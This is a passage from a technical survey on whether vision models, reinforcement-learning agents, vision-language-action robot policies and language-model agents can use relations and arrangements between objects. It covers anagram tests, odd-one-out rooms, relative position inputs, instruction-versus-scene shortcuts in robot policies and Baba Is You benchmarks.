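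Limiting attention to near neighbours sharply reduced the Configural Shape Score, especially in the middle layers, while blocking attention to them had little or no effect. The network's patches are much smaller than the 16 pieces of the anagram, and a neighbourhood of two steps covers roughly one piece. A network restricted to that neighbourhood has information about the pieces but cannot relate them to each other in that layer.

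However, the first condition is more severe than the second. Each patch has at most 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, so the first condition blocks at least 243 of the 256 patches and the second blocks at most 13. Blocking 243 randomly chosen patches would be a better control. Still, the first condition disrupted the low-scoring ViT-B/16 less, which would be surprising if any heavy blocking did equal damage.

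A comparison of the models' internal features also points to the middle layers. In EVA-CLIP, which was trained with captions and scored 77.8%, early layers gave similar features to two images made of the same pieces. Just past the midpoint, two wolves made of different pieces began to resemble each other more than a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar the features were. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces remained the most similar in every layer. The low-scoring network's features therefore still described the pieces better than the whole, so its errors did not arise only when it chose a label at the end.

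A model might recognize an animal only from the seams where two pieces meet. BagNet tests this because its small windows can cover parts of the seams but not the whole layout. Versions with windows of 9, 17 and 33 pixels scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. This rules out very local strategies, but not ones that use two or three neighbouring pieces, since each piece is about 64 pixels wide.

How a model encodes position matters too. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned list of numbers to each patch to mark its place in the image. *Rotary position embedding* instead rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares, by an angle proportional to position. The dot product of lists from positions m and n then depends on position only through the displacement n − m. Versions of ViT-B/16 with rotary embeddings scored between 49% and 53%, more than twice the standard model's 23.6%, although they also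 learned from labels. If the training was otherwise alike, making displacement easy to use accounts for much of the gap between the two models called ViT-B/16.

Doshi and colleagues nevertheless think training objectives matter most. DINOv2 trains a *student* network, which processes small crops of an image, to match the output of a *teacher* network, which processes large ones. To predict the teacher's output from a crop of a leg, the student has to learn what the leg belongs to. Captions may have a similar effect because they describe a whole scene. Filling in hidden pixels, another way of learning without labels, seems less effective. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing trained models that also differ in other ways. SigLIP, for instance, learned from far more images than the standard ViT-B/16 and gave its answers by matching images to category names. To isolate the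 effect of the objective, someone would have to train the same network on the same images using each objective in turn.

### What an anagram score means for an agent

Convolutional networks can be sensitive to arrangement when it helps with their task. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, studied two networks trained to identify faces. Changing the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, altered the networks' features more than replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's. It is hard to match the size of a shift in spacing to that of a new pair of eyes, so the clear effect of spacing matters more than which effect was larger. A network needs such details to tell thousands of faces apart, but usually not to tell a wolf from an elephant in a photograph. This agrees with Elder's suggestion about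 training tasks.

The anagrams test the arrangement of parts *within one object* from a familiar category. A model trained on many pictures of wolves can store how a wolf's parts fit together. It cannot store relations such as "these two things are identical" or "the block after BABA IS reads YOU" in the same way unless its training included something like them. Caption-trained models such as CLIP tend to do well on anagrams, but the CLIP transformer that Puebla and Bowers tested still got more than a quarter of its same-different judgments wrong on new kinds of shape. A high Configural Shape Score therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder represents relations between objects.

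A low score doesn't prove that an agent will fail, either. The score depends on the label a model gives to the whole image, but an agent can take features from each patch and combine them itself. Those features may still contain the arrangement even if the model's final layers don't use it. One could test this in the grid game by freezing a low-scoring and a high-scoring encoder and training the same policy on each. If only the agent with the high-scoring encoder learned to use the word blocks in new positions, the encoder would be a likely source of the difficulty.

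### Current multimodal models

Today's multimodal models take images as well as text and learn from far more than object labels. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) still reported notable limitations in their spatial understanding. The models have improved a great deal since, but tests from late 2026 show that perception remains a weak point.

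*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if they got it right on every repeated try and every closely related version. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols.

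The 73% covers all of perception, including counting and colour, so it does not isolate arrangement. Because it is a share of the errors, it also depends on which questions the benchmark contains. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. They had also planned a category for structural analogies, which ask whether A is to B as C is to D, but it ended up with no questions.

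Some of the perception questions require a model to relate parts of an image to each other. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam, so the model must match each wisp of steam to a mug. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which depends on the order of the letters. But a model can also get these wrong by overlooking faint steam or misjudging a colour. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the related versions change the wording, the objects or the layout. An error on one version could come from any of these changes.

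*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong first answers from 24 models by cause. The questions were about what people grasp at a glance. Perception accounted for 53% of the errors, inferences about things not directly visible for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. The perception group includes errors about which way something faces, whether things line up and whether one thing would fit into another, all of which involve arrangement. But the two most common causes were missing a decisive cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%), which means many errors arose before the model could relate one thing to another.

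A few questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS) depend on relations between objects. One shows a long shelf of law books and asks whether two more would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three tries, according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a post by one of the companies that built the test. Answering correctly requires comparing the width of the gaps with the width of the books. When five or more models failed a question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

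*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models have consistent weaknesses on 2,876 perception questions that people find easy, ranging from reading text to tracking objects. The results show that the models' vision is unreliable, but the questions are too varied to show whether the models find relations harder than single objects.

The matching experiment by Minegishi and colleagues is more specific, and its results are more favourable, since leading models could use an arrangement of several objects when the pattern was conspicuous. Researchers could measure how reliably models do this by applying the anagram design to whole scenes. Each pair of images would show the same objects in two arrangements, and the model would answer the same question about both. The correct answers would differ, and the model would get credit only if it gave both. A model that could name every object but failed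 these pairs would have a problem with arrangement itself.

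## Agents trained by reward on relational tasks

The pretrained vision models were tested on whole pictures, but an agent in a room may see only part of the scene. It then has to remember one object while it looks at another. It may also get a single reward after dozens of steps, so it can't tell from the reward whether it looked in the wrong place or gave the wrong answer. But an agent can also choose its viewpoint, and a good one can make a relation much easier to detect. Neither partial views nor delayed rewards explain why the word-block agent failed, because it had a full view of its board and failed even when it learned by imitation.

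### The odd one out

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2022), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues put an agent in a room with four objects, one of which differs from the other three in a single respect. The agent earns a reward of 1 for picking that object and nothing for picking any other. In the two-dimensional version, the agent sees the whole room from above, and the objects vary in colour, shape, texture and position, such as in a corner or against a wall. In the three-dimensional version, size replaces shape, and the agent sees the room in first person, so it often has to compare objects from memory.

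In every respect that doesn't matter, the objects form two pairs, as in this example:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple | Triangle | Striped | Corner |
| 2 | Green | Triangle | Solid | Wall |
| 3 | Purple | Square | Solid | Corner |
| 4 | Purple | Square | Striped | Wall |

Object 2 is the odd one out because it is the only green one. An agent cannot determine this before it has seen object 4, because among the first three objects, object 1 has a unique texture, object 3 has a unique shape, and object 2 has a unique colour and position. The cue is configural because an object's own features are not enough to determine whether it is the odd one out.

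Some agents learned from reward alone. Others also had to produce sentences that a program supplied as training targets. When the agent stood next to an object, the target sentence described that object's colour, texture, shape and position. After the agent chose an object, another sentence gave the reason the choice was right or wrong, for example that the object was the only striped one. The agent never received these sentences as input and did not need them in the evaluation.

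| Room | Reward alone | Reward and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 62% | 91% |
| Three-dimensional | 30% | 93% |

In three dimensions, the agents without explanations did little better than picking an object at random, which would succeed 25% of the time. In two dimensions, they learned the position version quickly and the colour version partly, but made little progress on shape and texture. If the four versions are equally frequent, an agent that solved position and colour perfectly and guessed on the rest would score 62.5%.

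The easier versions seem to have interfered with the harder ones. Agents without explanations did learn something about shape and texture when only those two features could matter, and explanations made no difference when only position or colour could matter. These comparisons used two runs per condition, and limiting the task to two versions also gave the agents more practice on each. The results still fit the earlier evidence that a network can fail to learn a cue because an easier one is present.

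### Which kind of uniqueness the agents preferred

Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents in rooms where one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three identified the right object. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while a fourth was not unique in any of these. Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the unique colour 55% of the time, the one with the unique shape 24% and the one with the unique texture 15%.

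Other agents received explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. In the test, they chose the object with the unique colour 96% of the time after colour explanations, the unique shape 88% after shape explanations, and the unique texture 86% after texture explanations. The rewards were the same for all of these agents, so the explanations alone determined which rule they applied.

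The agents that favoured colour still had to compare objects, because an object is unique in colour only if no other object shares its colour. Their preference for colour is therefore not a preference for single objects over relations. The test shows which relation an agent tends to learn first. In the maze experiments with gems and lines, by contrast, an agent could follow the colour of a single object.

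In a harder task, agents had to find out whether the correct object was the one with a unique colour, shape or texture. Each episode had four trials, and the same feature mattered in all of them. In each of the first three trials, the agent could change one feature of one object and then pick an object to see whether it earned a reward. In the last trial, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, and the reward was ten times as large.

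On the hard levels, the objects started out in pairs, for example two red and two blue. Turning one red object blue makes the other red object unique, so the agent has to change one object and pick another. Agents with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time on these levels, compared with 25% for agents without them.

Sparse reward only partly explains why agents need help with this task. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), agents learned the same task by imitating an expert, so they had a correct action to copy at every step. They still learned it less readily without explanations. Explanations also still determined which kind of uniqueness the agents chose when training left that choice open.

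### Why the sentences helped

A sentence contains much more information than a reward. When an agent picks one of four objects at random, learning whether it was right provides 0.81 bits. The two-dimensional room has 19 colours, 11 shapes, 6 textures and 4 kinds of position, which makes 5,016 possible descriptions of an object. If all are equally likely, each description provides 12.3 bits.

The amount of information cannot be the whole reason, though. All the agents in the main two-dimensional experiment also learned to reproduce the image they saw, by predicting about 29,000 numbers at every step. This extra training signal was not enough on its own, and agents given explanations did well without it. Sentences drawn at random from other rooms didn't help. Sentences about the right room that ignored what the agent was doing helped in the basic task, but agents learned much more slowly from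 them.

In the basic task, an agent that learned only to describe the object beside it still learned to find the odd one out, even though it never had to say which object was unique. In the three-dimensional room, descriptions alone worked about as well as descriptions and reasons together. Once the network represented each object's features clearly, reward was apparently enough to teach it the comparison. Part of the difficulty of learning a configural cue may therefore be recognizing its elements.

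But practice at recognizing single features did not always help. Lampinen and colleagues replaced half of the episodes with a simpler task, in which the agent received a word such as "red" and had to pick the matching object. This barely changed how well it learned to find the odd one out. They suggest that explanations work better because the agent receives them in situations where the features matter. In the hard experimentation task, the agent learned nothing from descriptions alone but learned somewhat when given reasons for the reward.

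Giving the agent the sentences as input did not help either, and it reduced the benefit of predicting them. An agent that already has the sentence can copy it without learning to extract the features from the image. Role injection worked as an input in the grid game because it supplied the missing part of the rule, but an agent given a description of one object must still compare that object with the others.

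### Comparing objects from different viewpoints

An agent that can move has to learn where to look as well as how to answer. Solbach and Tsotsos (2025), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, simulated a room with two block figures mounted 1.2 metres apart. The figures came from a set of twelve shapes, with one rotated 0, 90 or 180 degrees relative to the other. The agent had to decide whether their shapes matched. It chose among a fixed number of viewpoints, pointed its camera at one of the figures, and answered when ready. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, with small penalties for looking away from the figures or choosing a viewpoint outside the room.

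With ordinary PPO training, the agent learned the task only when it had six viewpoints. Solbach and Tsotsos then tried a *curriculum*, a series of lessons that begins with easy cases. One version had 13 lessons, which went from simple to complex shapes. Within each level of complexity, they went from small to large rotations. The other version ordered the lessons by how accurately people had judged the same cases. For the more complex shapes, this version began with rotations of 90 degrees instead of 0.

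| Viewpoints | No curriculum | Intuitive order | Human-based order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| 12 | about 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 24 | about 50% | 93% | 94% |
| 48 | about 50% | 0% | 79% |
| 72 or 96 | about 50% | 0% | 50% |

Guessing would score 50%. An agent can score 0% only if it fails to answer, since even random answers would sometimes be right.

The reward itself may explain why extra viewpoints caused so much trouble. Ignoring the small penalties, an agent that answers correctly with probability a earns an average of

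a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

While the agent is still guessing, a is 0.5 and the average reward is zero from every viewpoint, so the agent can't learn from the reward which viewpoints are useful. But it can't learn to answer well without a useful viewpoint. As with an exclusive-or, neither choosing a useful viewpoint nor knowing how to answer from one raises the reward without the other. Easy lessons may help because the agent can learn to answer from more of the viewpoints.

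The advantage of the human-based order is less certain. It was decisive only with 48 viewpoints. The table's averages also leave out runs that failed after a bad random start or when the agent suddenly forgot what it had learned, so they describe successful training better than typical training.

People judged the physical version of the task correctly 93.8% of the time. The agents with 6 and 12 viewpoints did better, but people had to move freely through a real room, walking 16.6 metres and taking 47.5 seconds on average. When the simulated agent could also move freely, it scored 0% both with ordinary training and with the human-based curriculum.

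The agents also solved the task differently from people, who usually looked at one figure and then the other, which requires memory. The best agent with 12 viewpoints made 44.5% of its choices from a single location, where it could see both figures at once. All the successful agents relied on a few such viewpoints, which let them compare the figures within one image instead of from memory, and they often requested the same view again.

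This strategy is sensible, but it may not require a general idea of "same". Twelve shapes and three relative rotations allow at most 432 combinations, few enough for a network to memorize from a few viewpoints. A test with new shapes would show whether the agents had learned to compare shapes.

Solbach and Tsotsos trained agents to copy people, using 791 recorded human trials, but the agents never did better than guessing. They attribute this to the mismatch between people's free movement and the agents' fixed viewpoints. Another likely reason is that looking at one figure at a time helps only an agent that remembers what it saw.

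### Supplying the objects

Many researchers avoid the visual part of the problem by giving the agent a list of objects instead of an image. In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of describing a game board to transformer-based agents. In their Game of Hidden Rules, nine pieces of various colours and shapes stand on a six-by-six board, and the agent must move them into four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which moves are legal, and the agent loses a point for each illegal move.

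The *feature-centric* agent received a separate map of the board for each colour and shape, and chose a cell and a bucket. The *object-centric* agent received a list of pieces with the colour, shape, column and row of each, and chose a piece and a bucket. The table shows how many games the agents needed before their error rate became low, as the median of five runs:

| Rule | Feature maps | List of pieces |
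|---|---|---|
| Each colour has its own bucket | 426 | 17 |
| Each quarter of the board goes to the nearest bucket | 14 | 33 |
| Remove pieces in reading order | 62 | 74 |
| Use the buckets in clockwise order | 3,592 | 53 |
| Remove one piece of each colour in turn | 17,353 | 2,114 |

With feature maps, reading order was easier to learn than a rule assigning each colour to a bucket, even though reading order is a relation between pieces and the colour rule depends on one piece at a time. This is probably because of how the agent chose its moves. If the agent always scores earlier cells higher and can choose only occupied cells, it will follow reading order without comparing pieces. To learn the colour rule, it has to connect each colour with the right bucket in all 36 cells.

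The list of pieces reversed the order of difficulty of these two rules because the agent could apply what it had learned about red to a red piece anywhere. The form of the input can therefore matter more than whether a person would describe the rule as relational. But the rule of taking the colours in turn, which requires the agent to combine its previous moves with the pieces that remain, took longest to learn with both inputs.

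The list also helped with new positions. Mathew and colleagues trained agents with pieces only on the white squares of a checkerboard, then tested them on the whole board. For most rules, the object-centric agents made about as many errors in training as in the test. The feature-centric agents generally made 50% to 75% of their errors in the test. This rose to 90% when each colour or shape had its own bucket, and to almost 100% when the bucket depended on the quarter of the board. The white squares include every row and column, so the object-centric agents had already seen each coordinate, though not every combination of row and column.

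### Supplying a point of comparison

A list of objects usually gives their positions relative to a corner of the screen, but many decisions depend on where objects are relative to each other. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these absolute positions with positions relative to one chosen object, the *anchor*. If p_i is an object's position and p_a the anchor's, the agent receives

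Δp_i = p_i − p_a.

When positions are given relative to the player, a treasure in column 9 and a player in column 4 produce the same input as a treasure in column 5 and a player in column 0, provided both pairs are in the same row. The method also gives velocities relative to the player. It preserves the relations between the other objects, because subtracting one object's relative position from another's gives the distance between them.

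The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games, usually with the player's figure as the anchor. A score of 1 corresponds to human performance and 0 to random play. They also shifted the whole scene in ten of the games without changing its layout:

| Input and network | Score | Loss after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, convolutional network | 0.69 | 88% |
| Absolute positions, simple network | 0.62 | 44% |
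| Relative positions, simple network | 0.77 | 5% |
| Absolute positions, transformer | 0.54 | 50% |
| Relative positions, transformer | 1.10 | about 1% |

A list of objects was not enough by itself, since both networks did worse with absolute positions than the convolutional network did with pixels. The small losses with relative positions are due to chance, because a shift does not change the relative input. A few games account for much of the transformer's larger gain.

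Relative positions also helped in continuous control. In a simulated game of table football, with the ball as the anchor, a transformer with absolute positions scored 73 of 50,000 goals against the same network with relative positions. In a game of tag, the network with relative positions caught the target 22.4 times in 500 steps, compared with 1.8 for the one with absolute positions. Here the researchers also rotated the positions to match the direction the player was facing.

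Tag also shows why the choice of anchor matters. The agent did nearly as well with the target as the anchor, catching it 20.7 times, but made only 1.4 catches with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a moving distractor. Anchoring to a landmark also keeps the input the same when the whole scene shifts, so that property cannot explain the improvement. The agent needed positions relative to an object that mattered for its next move.

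### Supplying the relations

In *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*, Puebla and Doumas (2022) gave an agent comparisons between objects as input, so it only had to learn which ones mattered. In the game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle sideways to hit a ball, the input showed whether the paddle was to the left of the ball, to the right of it or at the same horizontal position. It also included their vertical relation and the ball's direction of movement.

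It did so by building a decision tree for each action. A tree starts with a single estimate of how much reward the action will bring. If the estimate differs reliably between cases, for example when the paddle is left or right of the ball, the tree splits and keeps a separate estimate for each. The best Breakout agent learned to move left when the paddle was to the right of the ball, move right when the paddle was to the left, and stay put otherwise.

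A table covering every combination of relations would need 81 entries for Breakout, 78,732 for the tennis-like game Pong, and about 825 billion for the shooting game Demon Attack. But the best agent in Demon Attack based its policy on one relation, the horizontal position of its ship relative to the enemy's missile.

The form of the relations affected learning even here. Some trees split three ways, into left, level and right, while others split two ways, according to whether one of these relations was true. In Breakout, eight of ten runs with three-way splits averaged more than 50 points, compared with three of ten with two-way splits.

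Agents still could not reliably select a relation from reward. In Pong, three of the ten runs with three-way splits did no better than chance, even though the researchers had added a small reward for every step the agent stayed in the game. In the worst run, the agent made an early split based on whether the ball was moving up or down, and it never recovered because the method cannot undo a split.

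The meaning of a ready-made relation also has to fit the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent learn what such relations mean. The agent received rules such as "move right if you are left of a ladder", and a small network learned to use the distance between two objects to judge whether the relation held. A language model also wrote a rough definition of each relation, and training penalized the network for departing from it.

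In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the source of the definitions made a large difference:

| Source of the definitions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1,280 |
| Language model, fixed | 910 to 1,112 |
| Language model, adjusted by reward | 3,540 to 3,625 |
| Human expert, fixed | 3,683 |

Agents trained with reward alone could not reliably learn a useful meaning for the word "left", and the language model's definition did not fit the layout of the platforms. Combining reward with the language model's definitions worked almost as well as using the expert's definitions. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. In Seaquest, agents scored 953 with reward alone and between 874 and 981 with the combination.

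Agents with high scores did not always use relations as intended or achieve the game's main goal. Some agents applied "left of the ladder" to a ladder on another platform. In the full version of Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions earned the highest score but never rescued all six divers, which is the game's main goal. The agent with definitions learned from GPT-4o and reward rescued all six about once per game.

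### What each remedy leaves to the agent

These methods supply different parts of the solution, so their scores do not measure the same ability:

| Remedy | Information supplied | Left to learn | Needed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences to predict | Features of objects, reasons for rewards | Comparing the objects | No |
| Ordered lessons | Which cases are easier | The whole task | No |
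| List of objects | Features and positions | Which comparisons matter | Yes |
| Relative positions | The list and a point of comparison | Which objects and distances matter | Yes |
| Ready-made relations | The result of each comparison | Which relations matter | Yes |
| Rules with rough definitions | Relevant relations and their approximate meaning | Their exact meaning in the game | Yes |

Only the agents trained with the sentences or the lessons worked from images by themselves after training. The other methods relied on a program to locate the objects, either from the game's memory or by their known colours and shapes. Derstroff and colleagues assume perfect detection and choose the anchor by hand. Their results show how useful the right input is, but not that an agent can learn to produce it.

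In the grid game, the horizontal distance the agent has to cover is n p (x_F − x_B), where n and p stand for the first noun and the first property in the row of word blocks. Giving positions relative to Baba would supply x_F − x_B, but the agent would still have to combine the two words. Giving positions relative to the controlled object would reveal which object that is, because someone would have to read the words to choose that anchor. A sentence naming the controlled object would supply the product n p as a training target, and in the test the agent would have to work out the product from the blocks.

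## Robot policies and language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far had to learn to recognize objects, and sometimes letters, while they learned the rule. Agents built on models pretrained on huge collections of images and text start with much of that knowledge. If agents struggled with configural cues only because they lacked experience, these pretrained agents should struggle much less.

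One such agent is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. It combines a pretrained vision-language model with a component that produces arm movements, and it usually learns by imitating demonstrations. The right movement depends on both inputs. If a red cup and a blue cup stand on an upper and a lower shelf in either order, the robot can't tell whether to reach up or down from the word "red" alone or from the picture alone. The instruction and the scene therefore form an exclusive-or, as the word blocks did. Yet these policies often act on only one of the inputs.

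### When one input makes the other redundant

Let V be the image, L the instruction and A the action in the demonstration. The information that the instruction adds about the action, for a policy that already has the image, is

I(A; L | V) = H(L | V) − H(L | V, A) ≤ H(L | V).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. Suppose the instruction is always "place the cube on the left" when the background is brown and "place the cube on the right" when it is white. The image then determines the instruction, so H(L | V) is zero and a policy that ignores the words can copy every demonstration. If 5% of the demonstrations pair the instruction with the other background, the instruction adds at most 0.29 bits of information. If both instructions are equally common with each background, it can add one bit.

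Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, blame an imbalance in the data, since each instruction accompanies many images and actions. Having many images per instruction does not by itself make the instruction redundant, because the same scene can appear with several instructions. But once the arm has started moving, its position often shows where the demonstrator is heading, so the instruction may matter only in the first few images of each demonstration.

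The image can become redundant in the same way. If the butter is in the same place in every demonstration that mentions it, the policy can find it from the word "butter" alone.

### Top, bottom, red and blue

*BeTTER*, a set of simulated robot tasks, includes a direct test of whether policies combine the two inputs. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task in which a policy had to grasp one of two objects, identified in the instruction by position ("top" or "bottom") or colour ("red" or "blue"). All the objects and places had appeared in training, but the test paired the instructions with new layouts. For example, "red" went with a downward movement in training, but the red object was at the top in the test. The table shows how often three policies grasped the right object. Guessing would give 50%.

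| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 had apparently linked each word to a movement, so it reached down for "red" even when the red object was at the top. Being-H0.5 did well on "top" but failed on "bottom" because it often took the upper object whatever the instruction. π0.5 often stopped early, and the researchers suspect this was because the word and the image favoured opposite movements, which cancelled out.

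"Top" and "bottom" describe how two objects are arranged, so this robot test comes closest to testing relations. But with only two places to choose from, a policy can map "top" to an upward movement without comparing the objects' positions. Although the colour words name a feature of a single object, a policy had to combine them with the picture. The results therefore depend more on whether a policy could succeed using one input alone than on whether the instruction named a relation.

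Another BeTTER task tests the order of steps. The policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to start with the burger, as in every demonstration. They also skipped the burger when an episode began with only one burger on the tray, because in training the fries had come next when a single burger remained.

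Xu and colleagues found a similar problem on a real robot. They gave π0.5 two tasks: putting items into a box and closing it, and placing an object on a container. It completed each task more than 80% of the time, and it handled the two instructions when they were given one after the other. When a single prompt contained both, it almost always failed, typically by trying to put everything into the box. All the objects were familiar, so the difficulty was in combining the parts of the instruction.

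The policy that Xu and colleagues built still did well on the combined prompts. They first trained its action component on images and movements without instructions, then added instructions in a second stage. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the layout or the instruction of familiar simulated tasks, the policy's average success rate was 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5. In real-world trials with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, it succeeded in 28 of 40, compared with 16 for π0.5.

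### Crossing the instruction with the scene

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, October 2026) studied policies that follow the scene and ignore the instruction. They trained each policy on two tasks, each with its own irrelevant visual cue, such as a camera angle, and then swapped the cues at test time. This is a cue-conflict test in which one of the cues is the instruction. They also counted how often a policy attempted the task that matched the visual cue instead of the instructed task.

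Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features. The total loss is

L = L_action + w L_task,

where w sets the strength of the second term. The classifier learns in the usual way to reduce L_task, but the method reverses the gradient before it reaches the visual part of the network. That part therefore changes its features to make the classifier fail. The images become an unstable guide to the task, while the instruction stays reliable.

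Here are the results for two simulated tasks filmed from very different angles, as averages of three training runs:

| Policy | Success with crossed cues, before → after | Followed the camera angle, before → after | Success with the usual cues, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
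| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

SmolVLA never followed the wrong cue but still failed 90% of the crossed tests before scrubbing, so a low score does not prove that a policy took a shortcut. The averages for π0.5 combine two runs in which scrubbing worked with one that still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly based on its results on crossed cues, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on a fresh test.

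The method also worked on a physical robot. The robot had to put a cup on the left or the right, and in training both the cup's colour and a background towel indicated the side. One version of SmolVLA went from 0% to 100% success with crossed cues, and another from 47.5% to 92.5%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

After scrubbing, the policy no longer relied on the cue, although a linear probe could still identify the task from its visual features. Increasing attention to the words was not enough by itself to prevent reliance on visual cues. When Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention to the image, π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of crossed tests.

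These experiments are about policies ignoring instructions, not about relations between objects. The two simulated tasks involved bowls in different locations, but the policy only had to tell two sentences apart. Some policies took the shortcut and others trained on the same demonstrations did not, so the training data are not the whole explanation.

### Seeing an object and reaching elsewhere

A policy can also rely on the instruction and neglect the scene. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six policies on simulated tabletop tasks. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object and left the instruction unchanged. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

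A policy that returned to the old place could have been following either the image or the instruction, so the researchers then kept the scene and asked for a different object in it. Three policies, including SmolVLA, still went to the place required by the scene's original task. The three in the π family mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes. The instruction therefore had some effect on where the π policies went, but it directed them to a place learned in training instead of to an object in the current image.

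π0.5 had not lost the ability to find the object. When the researchers moved an object, the attention from its name to the image moved with it, which did not happen in π0. An instruction can influence the action in π0.5 by two routes. It can change how the network processes the image, which then guides the arm, or it can reach the action component directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn, using a stricter count that credited the unmodified policy with 29 successful reaches in 200 episodes:

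| Blocked route | Reaches for the moved object | 
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Instruction through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Instruction directly to the action | 64 of 200 |

The first route combines the word with the picture, while the second can recall a place from the word alone. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same spot, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. Training on those scenes therefore did little to favor combining the word with the picture.

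Zhang and colleagues used this finding to correct the policy without retraining it. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps, each in a direction v that the network predicts. The correction replaces v with

v + a v_g − b v_d,

where v_g is the change in v due to the route through the image and v_d is the change due to the direct route. With a = 5 and b = 1, the share of episodes in which the arm reached a moved object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

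The correction helps only if the policy can already connect the name with the object. It raised the number of reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but it did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name did not reliably direct attention to the right object. Another method, which requires training, reached 78.8% of the moved objects in the same test.

These tests again ask for a single object by name and involve no relation between objects. But they show that a simpler association with one of two inputs can override a learned combination of both. In that respect, π0.5 differs from the small convolutional agent, whose encoder showed no sign of representing its role.

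On LIBERO-PRO scenes with a changed instruction, Xu and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in each group of tasks, while Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 29.6% across three of the same groups. The fine-tuning or some detail of the test must have differed, so comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between them.

### Language models play Baba Is You

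Language-model agents start Baba Is You with the same advantage as people who can read, because they already understand its rules as sentences.

In the Baba Is AI benchmark, Cloos and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash pictures of the board. A prompt explained the game and its blocks, and ten pictures with winning plans served as examples. The models wrote plans using three kinds of action: go to an object, make a rule or break a rule. They did not move the character step by step.

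In the simplest test, the model had to go to the object named in the active winning rule. GPT-4o was always right in the first four settings. One setting added both an irrelevant object and an irrelevant noun block. If that block named the irrelevant object, the model could choose correctly only by noticing which noun was lined up with IS WIN. GPT-4o could therefore probably read a simple configural cue from an image in 2024. All three models did worse when a second complete rule named an object that was not on the board.

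Every model had low accuracy when it had to combine what the examples had shown. The examples covered going to an object, making a rule first, and breaking a rule first. The test required breaking one rule, making another, and then going to the object. On another set of difficult boards, accuracy was between 15% and 20%. Some errors were visual, such as plans that mentioned objects not on the board. Others were planning errors, such as treating a clear path as blocked.

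A year later, most developers of such tests supplied the board as text. *Baba is Eval* (2025) explains that multimodal models usually did better with text than with screenshots. Even so, Claude 4 could reliably solve only the introductory level, which requires moving right eight times. By May 2026, several models could solve most of the opening stage, though *Baba is Agent* reports that only Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the stage's last level.

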